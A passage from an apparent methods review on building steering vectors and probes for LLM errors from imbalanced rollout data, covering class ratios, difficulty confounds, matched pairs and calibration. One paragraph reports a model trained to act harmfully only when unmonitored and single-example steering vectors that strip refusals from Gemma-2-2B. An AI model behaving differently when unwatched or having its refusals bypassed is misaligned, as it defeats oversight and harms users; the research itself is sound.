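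For a researcher working with a model's own errors, 150 isn't a general target. Both halves of each of Braun's pairs contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the question's content. Correct and incorrect rollouts on different questions don't cancel this way, which makes R larger. His classes were also always equal in size, so the experiment didn't directly test a ratio of 12 to 1.

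Braun also found that vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. In those datasets, the pair differences pointed in similar directions, so R was small. Slow convergence may therefore mean that the behaviour has no single consistent direction, which more data won't fix. Steering doesn't strictly require convergence, since the vectors Braun built from seven different prompt formats pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

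In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how dataset size affects steering. They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, normally from 200 examples per behaviour, split evenly between the two classes. For this test, they varied the number of examples and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. In their example, a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. With larger datasets, the quality of the text also remained good up to higher strengths.

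Noisier vectors from small datasets would explain this, because a stronger push then adds more noise as well as more of the behaviour. But part of the effect could come from the vectors' lengths. Noise makes v longer, since its expected squared length is that of δ plus the noise term. With R at 50 and classes of 41 and 242, v would be about 1.6 times as long as δ. Bas and Novak found that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew. If they applied the vectors at their raw lengths, then the higher strength on a larger dataset partly made up for a shorter vector. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

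The size of the gap between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). But Braun found that steering worked better when the two classes overlapped less along the vector. His measure divides the gap by the scatter, which may explain the different result, though the models and behaviours also differed. A large raw gap from a few rollouts can be mostly noise.

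### What the class ratio does to logistic regression

A probe trained by logistic regression responds to the class ratio differently from a difference of means. Suppose first that the model is correctly specified, meaning that the log-odds of a correct rollout, log(p / (1 − p)), really equal w · h + b. If a researcher keeps a random share s₁ of the correct rollouts and s₀ of the incorrect ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at every activation by s₁/s₀. The log-odds become

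w · h + b + log(s₁/s₀)

The weights w stay the same, and only the intercept b changes. On the invented benchmark, correct rollouts outnumber incorrect ones by about 12 to 1, and log(924/76) is 2.5. A probe trained on equal classes would therefore have an intercept 2.5 lower than one trained on all 1,000 rollouts. If the probe trained on equal classes gives a rollout a 20% probability of being correct, the probe trained on all 1,000 gives it 75%. Both rank the rollouts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.5 they flag very different numbers of rollouts.

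Wenkmann and Garreau analyze the extreme case, in which the number of random examples N grows without limit. The intercept then falls without limit, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in N. They assume that the weights converge, and checked this on their data.

Real activations rarely fit the model exactly, and then the class ratio can change the weights too. This can happen when the two classes scatter in different directions. Suppose activations have two entries and the class averages differ by 1 in each. Both classes follow normal distributions, but correct rollouts have a variance of 1 in the first entry and 4 in the second, while incorrect rollouts have the reverse. If errors are extremely rare, logistic regression relies mainly on the first entry, where correct rollouts vary less, and its weights approach the ratio 1 to 0.25. If correct rollouts are extremely rare, the weights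 approach the ratio 0.25 to 1, a direction about 62 degrees away. With classes of equal size, the two weights are equal. The difference of means is (1, 1) at every class ratio, apart from sampling noise.

Regularisation also makes the direction depend on the ratio. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss, which keeps the weights small. When the penalty is very strong, the solution is approximately

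w ≈ (π₁π₀ / 2λ) × (difference of means)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. Their product is 0.25 for equal classes and 0.07 on the invented benchmark, so the same penalty acts about 3.6 times as strongly on the unequal data. A weaker penalty lets the weights move away from the difference of means, towards entries that separate the classes with little scatter. The same λ can therefore give two different directions at two class ratios, even if the unpenalised weights would be identical. A researcher who compares ratios should choose λ separately for each, on data kept apart from the final test.

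Stopping training early has a similar effect. Im and Li note that the first training step from weights near zero points roughly along the difference of means, and that later steps can move well away from it, especially with few samples. Their classes are equal in size. With unequal classes and an intercept that also starts at zero, the first step points along n₁ times the average activation of one class minus n₀ times the average activation of the other. On the invented benchmark, that direction is mostly the average correct activation. Subtracting the overall average from every activation before training removes the problem.

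### Vectors from principal components depend on the ratio

Some steering methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the activations of both classes together, PCA doesn't use the labels at all. It finds the class difference only if that difference is the largest source of variation. The variance along the line between the class averages is

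variance within the classes + π₁π₀ ‖δ‖²

The second part shrinks as the classes become more unequal. Suppose the class averages are 4 apart, the variance within each class along the line between them is 1, and an unrelated property such as response length has a variance of 3. With equal classes, the variance along that line is 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 5, which is more than 3, so PCA finds the class difference. At the invented benchmark's class ratio, with nothing else changed, the variance is only 1 + 0.07 × 16 = 2.1, so PCA returns response length instead.

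Another version applies PCA to the differences within matched pairs. PCA normally subtracts the average difference before computing directions of variation, but that average is what the researcher wants. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by the same perfect steering vector, no variation would remain after the subtraction.

Im and Li found that both versions of PCA can fail even when the classes are the same size. On questions testing whether the model would refuse, the two versions scored 64% and 66%, against 90% for the difference of means. On questions about self-awareness, both scored 32%, against 80%. When they plotted the activations for one behaviour, the two classes differed in a direction almost at right angles to the PCA vectors. Unequal classes would make this failure more likely when PCA uses the pooled activations.

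### A probe can separate any labels

If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on a line, a straight line can separate them by label, however two labels are assigned. With four points, some assignments can't be separated. In general, a linear probe with d weights and an intercept has d + 1 numbers to adjust, and giving each of n rollouts a chosen score sets n equations. If n is at most d + 1 and the rollouts' activations are affinely independent (like three points that don't lie on a line), the equations have a solution for any choice of scores. The probe can then separate the rollouts under any labels, even labels for whether an item's number is odd or even.

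Nguyen and colleagues' probes were in this position, with at least 2,560 entries per activation and only about 260 to 1,100 rollouts in each training set. Despite a ridge penalty, the training AUROC was 1.00 in every setting. On new rollouts, the GPQA probes scored between 0.61 and 0.70, while some MMLU probes reached 0.98. The training AUROC therefore gave no information about which probes had learned something useful.

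Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite solution on separable data. Once the probe separates the classes, larger weights always reduce the loss and push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The penalty, or the point where training stops, determines which of the many separating directions the researcher gets.

Of the two probes from the start of this section, the one with more unequal classes scored higher on test data. It was trained on 41 and 242 rollouts and had an AUROC of 0.70, while the one trained on 171 and 112 had 0.61. This isn't evidence that unequal classes help, because the probes involve different models, cues and layers, and choosing the layer on the test data raised both scores. The test sets were also small. If the more unequal probe's 139 test rollouts had the same class shares as its training data, only about 20 of them mentioned the cue, which gives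 a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84 for its AUROC. The interval for the other probe is about 0.52 to 0.70, so the results are compatible with no difference.

More rollouts didn't always help either. Probes trained on all four GPQA cues together had about four times as much data but reached only 0.57 to 0.59. Perhaps the four cues have no shared direction that a probe can easily find. With larger test sets, the chosen layer was also less likely to score well by chance.

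A difference of means has fewer ways to overfit, but it still separates its own training data better than new data, because each training rollout is included in its class average. If the researcher scores each training rollout by its dot product with v, the gap between the two classes' average scores is exactly ‖v‖², which includes noise. On new rollouts, the expected gap is only about ‖δ‖². With R at 50, the training gap would be 1.7 times the gap expected on new rollouts for the set of 171 and 112, and 2.4 times for the set of 41 and 242. A plot of training activations along their own steering vector can therefore show two separate groups where new data would overlap.

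### Using shuffled labels as a control

A shuffled-label control shows what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to learn:

1. Keep the activations and the class counts, but assign the labels at random. If a question has several rollouts, shuffle in a way that preserves their grouping, for example by swapping whole sets of labels between questions with the same number of rollouts.
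2. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of penalty and layer.
3. Score the probe on held-out rollouts, whose labels also come from the shuffle.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

When activations have more dimensions than there are rollouts, a probe trained on shuffled labels will usually reach a training AUROC of 1.00 too. If the researcher fixes the layer in advance, the held-out scores for shuffled labels should average 0.5, and their spread shows how high a score can get by chance when the minority class is small. If the researcher picks the best of 40 layers on the test set, the shuffled-label scores will average more than 0.5, and the excess shows how much that choice inflates the result.

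The shuffled-label control also works for a difference of means. A vector built from shuffled labels is almost entirely noise, so its squared length estimates the noise term. Let L be the squared length of the real vector and L₀ the average squared length of the shuffled ones. The cosine between v and δ is then roughly √(1 − L₀/L). If L₀ is 60% of L, the cosine is about 0.63. Adding shuffled vectors during generation, scaled to the length of the real one, also tests whether any vector of that length would change the behaviour.

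A probe can pass this test by detecting difficulty rather than errors, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the activations, including the link with difficulty. On the invented benchmark, a probe that detects only whether an item is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.82, far above the shuffled scores. The researcher can check for this by shuffling the labels separately within the easy and the hard items, which preserves the link with difficulty. A probe can still reach about 0.82 on these shuffled data, so the probe trained on the real labels has to score higher than that.

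### Do more complex probes help with scarce data?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests of probes on small and unequal classes to see whether sparse autoencoders would help. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number intended to represent one recognisable concept. If that works, a probe would need only a few of these numbers and should be easier to train on limited data.

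The team collected 113 two-class datasets, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and read the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. One experiment varied the training size across 20 values from 2 to 1,024 examples. Another varied one class's share of the examples across 19 values from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test set. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC. They chose once among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and once with sparse-autoencoder probes added.

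Adding the new probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class share. The same was true for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Results sometimes improved on individual datasets, but not in a way that let the researchers pick a better method overall. A researcher with 40 errors therefore seems unlikely to make up for the shortage by switching to this kind of probe.

With the smallest training sets, most methods had a perfect validation score, so validation scores were no help in telling good probes from bad ones. With one positive and one negative example held out, for instance, the AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A shortage of examples therefore also makes it harder to choose the penalty, the layer or the type of probe.

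The experiments varied size and class share separately, but the variance formula combines them. For a difference of means, a set with a 5% minority class gives about the same variance as a balanced set a fifth of its size, so 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 190, or 95 per class. The formula doesn't hold exactly for logistic regression, but it shows roughly how much a small minority class reduces the effective sample size. Because the test sets had the same class shares as the training sets, the results don't show how a probe performs when the class ratio in use differs from the one in training.

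One of the datasets also has a consistent difference in format between its classes, which more examples wouldn't remove. The classes are texts written by people and texts written by ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop. A single sparse-autoencoder feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 at telling the two apart.

### Vectors trained on a single example

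Some steering vectors work well after training on one example, which might seem to contradict the warnings about small classes. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) start with a prompt and a target text. They add a vector to the model's activations and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability that the model writes the target. They then test the vector on other prompts. The same method can lower the probability of an unwanted text.

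One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had previously behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it had previously chosen the harmful one.

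The results depended heavily on the training example. In a test of whether steering could stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests, the best of 24 vectors succeeded on 96.9% of the requests, but only three succeeded on more than 70%. The paper suggests trying a vector on a few validation prompts before relying on it.

This success doesn't validate a difference of means from one or two examples, because the two methods use different information. At every step, optimisation uses the model to calculate how changing each entry of the vector would affect the probability of the target text. A difference of means doesn't use the model's output, and relies on averaging to cancel out incidental differences between the chosen rollouts. With one rollout per class and R at 50, the formula gives a cosine of only 0.10 with the true direction.

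The two methods don't seem to find the same direction either. Nguyen and colleagues also built optimised vectors, using about 283 target texts per setting instead of one. On GPQA with the professor cue, the cosine between these and the difference-of-means vectors was between −0.03 and 0.04 for all three models, close to what unrelated directions would give. Yet the two kinds of vector had similar effects on behaviour. An optimised vector can therefore change a behaviour while revealing little about how the model's activations normally differ when the behaviour occurs.

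Correctness is also a harder target for this method than refusal. Refusals start in much the same way on many prompts, so one target text can represent the behaviour. Correct answers differ from question to question, so a vector optimised to make the model answer "B" on one question may only make it more likely to answer "B" on the next.

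## Balancing the classes and what the direction then represents

A researcher with 924 correct and 76 incorrect rollouts will usually want to balance the classes before training. The five common ways to do this are discarding correct rollouts, giving incorrect ones more weight, drawing more rollouts, pairing a correct and an incorrect rollout on the same item, and writing examples by hand or from a template. All five can make the classes count equally, but some leave other differences between the classes, such as the difficulty of the questions.

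### Discarding rollouts and weighting the loss

The researcher can balance the classes by keeping all 76 incorrect rollouts and a random 76 of the 924 correct ones. This needs no new rollouts, and the probe trains faster. But for a difference of means, discarding rollouts only adds noise. By the variance formula, going from 41 and 242 rollouts to 41 and 41 raises the variance by 71%, and going from 76 and 924 to 76 and 76 raises it by 85%. Averaging the vectors from many random draws would recover the vector from all 1,000 rollouts, so there is no reason to discard any for this method.

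Chen, Quan and colleagues balanced their classes one to one in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026). They asked models to write references on 50 computer science topics, checked each field (such as the title or the authors) against a database, and trained a probe for each field to detect false entries. When they searched for individual neurons linked to false entries, they discarded examples from the larger class in both the training and test sets. Balancing this way would discard many more references for some fields than for others. Their main model got the authors right in about 14% of some 12,000 references, so balancing would keep about 3,300 references and discard 8,700. It got the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, right 54% of the time, so balancing would discard only about 900.

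Correct and incorrect references can still differ in other ways when their counts are equal. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that, perhaps because the model lists better-known papers first. If so, a probe could score well by distinguishing famous papers from obscure ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is evidence that they didn't all rely on a single signal like fame. But each probe learned from the tokens of only one field, so it might not have transferred even if it did rely on fame.

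Weighting the loss balances the classes while keeping every rollout. Each rollout's loss is commonly multiplied by n / (2n_c), where n is the total number of rollouts and n_c is the number in its class. On the invented benchmark, correct rollouts get a weight of 0.54 and incorrect ones 6.6, so each class has a total weight of 500. Copying every incorrect rollout about twelve times would have nearly the same effect. Neither method adds information, and both make the probe more sensitive to individual rollouts in the small class. If the grader mistakenly marks a correct answer as incorrect, that rollout counts as much as about twelve rollouts labelled correct.

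Zhang and colleagues weighted their loss by multiplying the penalty on correct answers by wα, where w is the ratio of incorrect to correct answers in the training data and α is a number they tuned. When α is 1, the two classes have equal total weight.

Class weights don't apply to a difference of means, which averages each class separately and so already gives the classes equal weight.

### Equal counts leave the difficulty difference in place

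For each item i, let aᵢ be the average activation of its incorrect rollouts and aᵢ + eᵢ the average of its correct ones. Write P(i | correct) for the share of all correct rollouts that come from item i, and P(i | incorrect) for its share of the incorrect ones. With many rollouts, the average correct activation is Σ P(i | correct)(aᵢ + eᵢ) and the average incorrect activation is Σ P(i | incorrect) aᵢ. Subtracting them gives

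v = Σ P(i | correct) eᵢ + Σ [P(i | correct) − P(i | incorrect)] aᵢ

The first sum is the within-item part, which averages the difference between a correct and an incorrect rollout on the same question. The second sum is the between-item part, which arises because the two classes come from different questions. It would remain even if every eᵢ were zero and activations therefore contained no information about which rollouts on a question went wrong.

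On the invented benchmark, hard items supply 15% of the correct rollouts and 79% of the incorrect ones. If a_E is the average aᵢ on easy items and a_H the average on hard items, the between-item part is

(0.85 − 0.21) a_E + (0.15 − 0.79) a_H = 0.64 (a_E − a_H)

The difference of means, v, therefore includes 0.64 times the easy–hard difference. Suppose activations have two entries, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking the question's ease. If correct and incorrect rollouts on the same item differ by (2, 0), and easy and hard items differ by (0, 5), then v is (2, 3.2), which points more towards ease than correctness.

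Random discarding removes correct rollouts from easy and hard items in proportion to their numbers, so about 15% of the 76 that remain are still on hard items, and the 0.64 is unchanged. Class weights don't change these shares either, since they give every correct rollout the same weight.

Steering along a difficulty direction may change performance directly. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports steering with the weights of linear probes that predict a problem's difficulty from activations. Steering towards "easy" improved performance at every level of predicted difficulty, while steering towards "hard" mostly made it worse on medium and hard problems. A vector built from correct and incorrect rollouts could therefore raise accuracy through its easy–hard component alone, so the improvement wouldn't show that the researcher had found a direction for correctness.

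### Matching on difficulty and drawing more rollouts

A researcher who knows which items are hard can remove the easy–hard component without new rollouts. The incorrect class has 16 rollouts on easy items and 60 on hard ones, so the researcher can choose 16 easy and 60 hard correct rollouts to match. A better method is to average all 784 correct rollouts on easy items and all 140 on hard items separately, then combine the two averages with weights of 21% and 79%. This gives a vector with about 24% more variance than the original, compared with 85% more when the unmatched correct rollouts are discarded.

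Real benchmarks have more than two levels of difficulty, so items within each group will still differ somewhat in difficulty. The difficulty measure also has to suit the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares difficulty for people with a model's own success rate. It finds that linear probes can predict both from activations at the end of the prompt, and that the two measures diverge as the model reasons for longer. Matching on human ratings could therefore leave much of the model's own difficulty in the vector, so a pass rate from separate rollouts is safer.

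Drawing more rollouts can also change the vector, depending on which items they come from. Sampling every item ten times would take 10,000 rollouts and leave the easy–hard component at 0.64. Sampling each hard item ten times and each easy item once would require only 2,800 rollouts, of which 2,184 would be correct and 616 incorrect. Hard items would then supply 64% of the correct class and 97% of the incorrect class, lowering the easy–hard component to 0.33.

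Removing the remaining imbalance this way takes many rollouts. An item with a pass rate of 0.98 needs 50 rollouts on average to produce one error, so getting an error from each of the 800 easy items would take about 40,000. Sampling only the hard items takes far fewer, but the vector then represents errors on hard questions.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove the between-item part without any measure of difficulty:

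1. Draw several rollouts on every item, for example eight.
2. Keep the items with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.
3. On each of these items, choose one correct and one incorrect rollout at random, and subtract the incorrect activation from the correct one.
4. Average these differences over the items.

The item's own average aᵢ appears in both halves of the pair, so it cancels, leaving an average of eᵢ over the items that supplied pairs. On the invented benchmark, eight rollouts per item, or 8,000 in total, give about 308 pairs.

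| Vector built from | Rollouts generated | Correct and incorrect used | Easy–hard component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 1,000 | 924 and 76 | 0.64 |
| Random discarding | 1,000 | 76 and 76 | 0.64 |
| Averages matched on difficulty | 1,000 | 924 and 76 | 0 |
| Ten rollouts on hard items, one on easy | 2,800 | 2,184 and 616 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs | 8,000 | 308 and 308 | 0 |

Pairing also cancels the noise caused by differences between questions. If those differences account for half the variance, 308 pairs give as precise an estimate as two classes of about 616 independent rollouts each.

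The pairs come from a different mix of items than the full set of rollouts. Hard items make up 61% of the pairs, but only 20% of the benchmark and 15% of the weight in the within-item part of the original vector. If errors on hard items differ from occasional slips on easy ones, the different mix will also change the vector.

One random pair per item leaves most of the rollouts unused. In its follow-up experiments, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies correctness in diffusion language models, instead subtracts each problem's average activation from all the attempts at that problem, then takes the difference of means between correct and incorrect attempts. An item with c correct and w incorrect rollouts then has a weight proportional to cw / (c + w). With eight rollouts, an item with only one outcome gets zero, an item with one error gets 0.875, and an even split gets 2. On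 the invented benchmark, hard items would have about 73% of the total weight with eight rollouts per item. A researcher who wants every mixed item to count equally can instead compute the difference between the correct and incorrect means on each item, then average those differences over the items.

No version of pairing can use an item on which every rollout had the same outcome. On the invented benchmark, this excludes 692 of the 1,000 items, nearly all of which the model solved every time. The excluded items matter more when a model fails often. In the mathematics data that Subhnil and colleagues collected, more than half of the incorrect rollouts (56% for the 4B model and 53% for the 8B one) were on problems that the model almost never solved, even when restarted from the bare question. Few of these would have a correct partner. Among the rollouts that were recoverable at first and then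 went wrong partway, about 71% had at least one correct rollout on the same problem, usually out of four attempts. Matched pairs would therefore mostly show how the model fails on problems it can solve, and would leave out any misconception that produces the same wrong answer every time.

### How much of a probe's score comes from the question

Probes have the same between-item problem, and the usual AUROC hides it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that, with few exceptions, studies reporting that activations predict reasoning outcomes don't control for problem difficulty. It counts work by Yuan and colleagues as a partial exception because they compared rollouts of the same problem, but some of their effects were as small as 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54 if the scores are normally distributed.

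*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two sources of an AUROC. Each correct–incorrect pair of rollouts comes either from one question or from two different ones. With N_same and N_diff pairs of each kind, and A_same and A_diff as the shares that the score puts in the right order,

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total on average. The logit gap, one of the tested measures of the model's certainty about the next token, ordered 80.1% of different-question pairs correctly but only 58.3% of same-question pairs, and its pooled AUROC was 0.799. Scores ordered different-question pairs better than same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure, and the 95% interval for the difference was above zero in 47 of them. These are certainty scores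 rather than trained probes, but the formula holds for any score.

The share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question would be even smaller on the invented benchmark, at about 0.07% with ten rollouts per question. Improving a probe's ordering of these pairs from chance to perfect would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found the same problem in trained probes. Their AUROC fell sharply across models and benchmarks when they had to rank rollouts on the same question. During a rollout, their AUROC first fell and then rose, whereas the model's accuracy when forced to answer immediately kept rising. The high early AUROC therefore probably reflected whether the model could solve the question, since the model hadn't yet worked out the answer.

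A question-only probe measures this component directly. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using activations from after the model had read the question but before it generated anything. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. These activations are identical for every rollout on an item, so such a probe can't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones on the same item, and its within-item AUROC is exactly 0.5. It can still be useful for other purposes, such as sending hard questions to a stronger model.

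A researcher who claims that a probe detects errors in reasoning should also train a question-only probe on the same items and report both AUROCs. The within-item AUROC, calculated on each mixed item and then averaged, is a more direct test. It requires repeated rollouts and, like matched pairs, leaves out items with only one outcome.

### Length, timing and answer format

The two rollouts in a matched pair can still differ in ways that have little to do with correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found such a difference while testing whether the activations of a looped model, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, predict correctness before the response states an answer. In 78% of 237 same-question pairs, the correct response stated its final answer later than the incorrect one. At any fixed point in the text, the incorrect response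 was therefore usually closer to its answer, and a probe could identify it by detecting that the model was about to finish.

From the text alone, a simple word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens ranked 76% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the probe. With difficulty information already included, adding the activations raised this classifier's AUROC across questions by only 0.014 (interval −0.023 to 0.050). The probe may still have detected something about correctness, but these results don't show that it found anything in the activations that wasn't already visible in the text.

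Matching the pairs on timing loses data. If the correct response is later in 78% of 237 pairs, it is earlier in about 52, so keeping equal numbers of each kind leaves about 104 pairs, less than half. The researcher could instead choose the correct and incorrect rollouts closest in length for each item, which keeps all the pairs but matches some of them poorly.

In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that activations changed more from layer to layer when a step in medical reasoning contained a factual error. To check whether longer or more complicated steps explained this, they grouped the steps by number of tokens and by line breaks, and the gap remained within every group. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, they judged the gap from plots of the main directions of variation, and they didn't match the steps on question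 or difficulty.

Subhnil and colleagues used regression to remove several differences at once. They predicted the probe's log-odds from five variables: rollout length, problem difficulty, source dataset, answer length and whether the answer was a number. They then subtracted this prediction from the log-odds and calculated the AUROC from the residual. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the 4B model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the 8B model. Both drops are just over a quarter of the margin above chance.

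The remaining signal could still include difficulty. A linear regression removes only straight-line relationships, and the difficulty variable was presumably each dataset's own rating, which may differ from the model's pass rate. The regression also corrects the probe's scores but not its direction, so steering with the same probe would still affect length and format.

Controlling for length can discard evidence of errors, because a model that makes a mistake may write more when it notices a contradiction and tries again. A monitor that only has to flag errors can legitimately use length, although a word count would provide it without any activations. Length is a bigger problem for a steering vector, because the vector may make the model write longer or shorter answers.

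Multiple-choice tests need a separate check for answer format. If the researcher reads activations at the final answer, the correct response in each pair always contains the letter from the answer key. These letters largely cancel out in the average if A, B, C and D are correct equally often. If C is correct in 40% of the pairs, the vector will point partly towards C. The researcher can give the pairs for each letter equal total weight, or read the activations before the model states its answer.

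### Written and templated examples

Researchers can avoid the imbalance by writing the examples themselves. For each question, they write one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, then record the model's activations as it reads each one. This gives equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the question's effect cancels, as in a matched pair, because both continuations follow the same question. Researchers can also make the two texts the same length, and they can use questions on which the model always succeeds or always fails. However, the model is reading text that someone else wrote, so its activations may differ from those it has when it produces the behaviour itself.

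For some behaviours this seems to make little difference. Nguyen and colleagues built a vector from templates in which the chain of thought either mentioned the planted cue or ignored it. They tested this vector and the one from labelled rollouts, each on the kind of data it came from. The two vectors' average effects on how often the model mentioned the cue were within 0.02 of each other for all three models. For Gemma-3 12B, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80, while unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero.

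The agreement on Gemma-3 12B is the most informative, because steering clearly worked on that model. On MMLU, every method compared raised the share of rollouts that mentioned the cue by 0.24 to 0.28. On Gemma-3 4B, steering had almost no effect with any vector, so similar results there are little evidence about templates.

A mention of a cue is easy to template because it takes only one sentence. Correctness is harder to template, because a wrong answer inserted by the researcher isn't a mistake the model made, and the model may represent that answer as false. A difference of means from such texts would then reflect how the model represents a false statement it reads, which may differ from its state when it follows a faulty argument and represents the result as true.

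The examples in the two classes can also come from different sources. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what the OLMo 2 models know, using multiple-choice questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote from passages in OLMo's training data. In such questions, the right option comes from a passage that OLMo has seen, while the wrong options are usually invented. A probe trained on these options could learn to separate familiar wording from unfamiliar wording instead of true answers from false ones.

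Ye and colleagues filtered their questions about events after OLMo's release to exclude anything the models might already know. They removed every question that any of three OLMo models answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts each, which they acknowledge biases the set towards questions the models fail. Because the models gave no correct open-ended answers to the remaining questions, a researcher who wanted pairs of correct and incorrect answers would have to take the correct ones from the answer key. If the incorrect ones came from the model's own rollouts, the probe could separate the classes by whether the model wrote the text.

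To avoid this, the same writer should produce both halves in the same way. For example, the researcher can ask a second model to write one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with similar length and layout. The researcher still needs a small set of the studied model's own rollouts as a test. If a probe trained on written examples can't rank natural correct and incorrect rollouts on the same item, it has probably learned something specific to the written examples.

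### Leaving the classes unequal

There is a good case for leaving the classes unbalanced. Unequal class sizes don't bias a difference of means, and in a correctly specified logistic probe they change only the intercept, which doesn't affect how the probe ranks examples. Balancing the classes also makes the predicted probabilities less accurate.

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual success rates, so that about 80% of the rollouts it scores at 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, the researcher sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct rollouts in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of rollouts in each bin. A probe with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. On the invented benchmark, a probe that gave every rollout a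 probability of 0.924 would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

A probe trained on equal classes is calibrated to a 50% failure rate, so it greatly overstates the risk of an error on the full invented benchmark. When it predicts a 50% chance of an error, the real chance is 7.6%, and when it predicts 10%, the real chance is about 0.9%. Weighting the loss to balance the classes has the same effect as discarding examples from the larger class.

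Subhnil and colleagues didn't weight their classes, although only about 17% of the 8B model's rollouts and 20% of the 4B model's were incorrect. The probes were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.024 on the 8B model and 0.014 on the 4B model. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B probe missed about 78% of the incorrect rollouts across all types of failure. This is expected of a calibrated probe that separates the classes only moderately well, because it gives few rollouts a greater than 50% chance of being incorrect.

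A different cutoff catches more errors without any rebalancing. If missing an error costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, the researcher should flag a rollout when its probability of being correct is below

C_m / (C_m + C_f)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.9. On the 8B model's data, a cutoff of about 0.83, the overall share of correct rollouts, would classify rollouts the same way as a cutoff of 0.5 for a balanced probe, provided the class ratio affects only the intercept.

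Zhang and colleagues got fairly good calibration even with a weighted loss. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. They describe it as below 0.1, but three values in their table are 0.13 or 0.14. They needed usable probabilities because they stopped the model's reasoning once the probe assigned a high enough probability that an intermediate answer was correct. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

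These results don't show that weighting is harmless, because there was no unweighted probe for comparison and α may have undone much of the weighting. On MATH, 84.4% of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's intermediate answers were correct. If the classes had equal total weight, a probe that learned nothing would score every answer at 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.34, but the actual ECE was 0.06. Either the classes' total weights were far from equal after tuning, or the probe separated the answers so well that most scores stayed near 0 or 1.

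Weighting the classes equally may still give a direction that ranks rollouts better when activations don't fit the logistic model exactly. Unequal classes also cause problems if the researcher chooses settings by accuracy, because a probe can score well by labeling every rollout correct when most of them are. Choosing settings by AUROC avoids that problem, but principal component analysis on pooled activations still depends on the class ratio.

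A probe that is well calibrated on the benchmark may also be poorly calibrated on other data. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe had an ECE of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on the harder AIME problems, so its probabilities were much less reliable on AIME. Its ranking stayed fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.76 on AIME. A researcher who only needs to rank rollouts or build a steering vector can ignore calibration.

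Someone who balances the classes and also needs probabilities can correct them afterwards. If the class ratio changed only the intercept, adding log(n₁/n₀) to the log-odds restores the original intercept, where n₁ and n₀ are the original numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. On the invented benchmark, this adds 2.5. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one number, can't make this correction because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever the divisor.

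If balancing also changes the direction of the weights, the researcher should refit both the scale and the intercept on separate rollouts with the natural class ratio. This takes much less data than training the probe, but its precision still depends on the number of minority-class examples. A random sample of 200 rollouts from the invented benchmark would contain about 15 errors, so the intercept would be uncertain by roughly ±0.5. A rollout with a true error probability of 7.6% could then get a prediction between about 5% and 12%.

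## Testing on a selected set and reporting the selection

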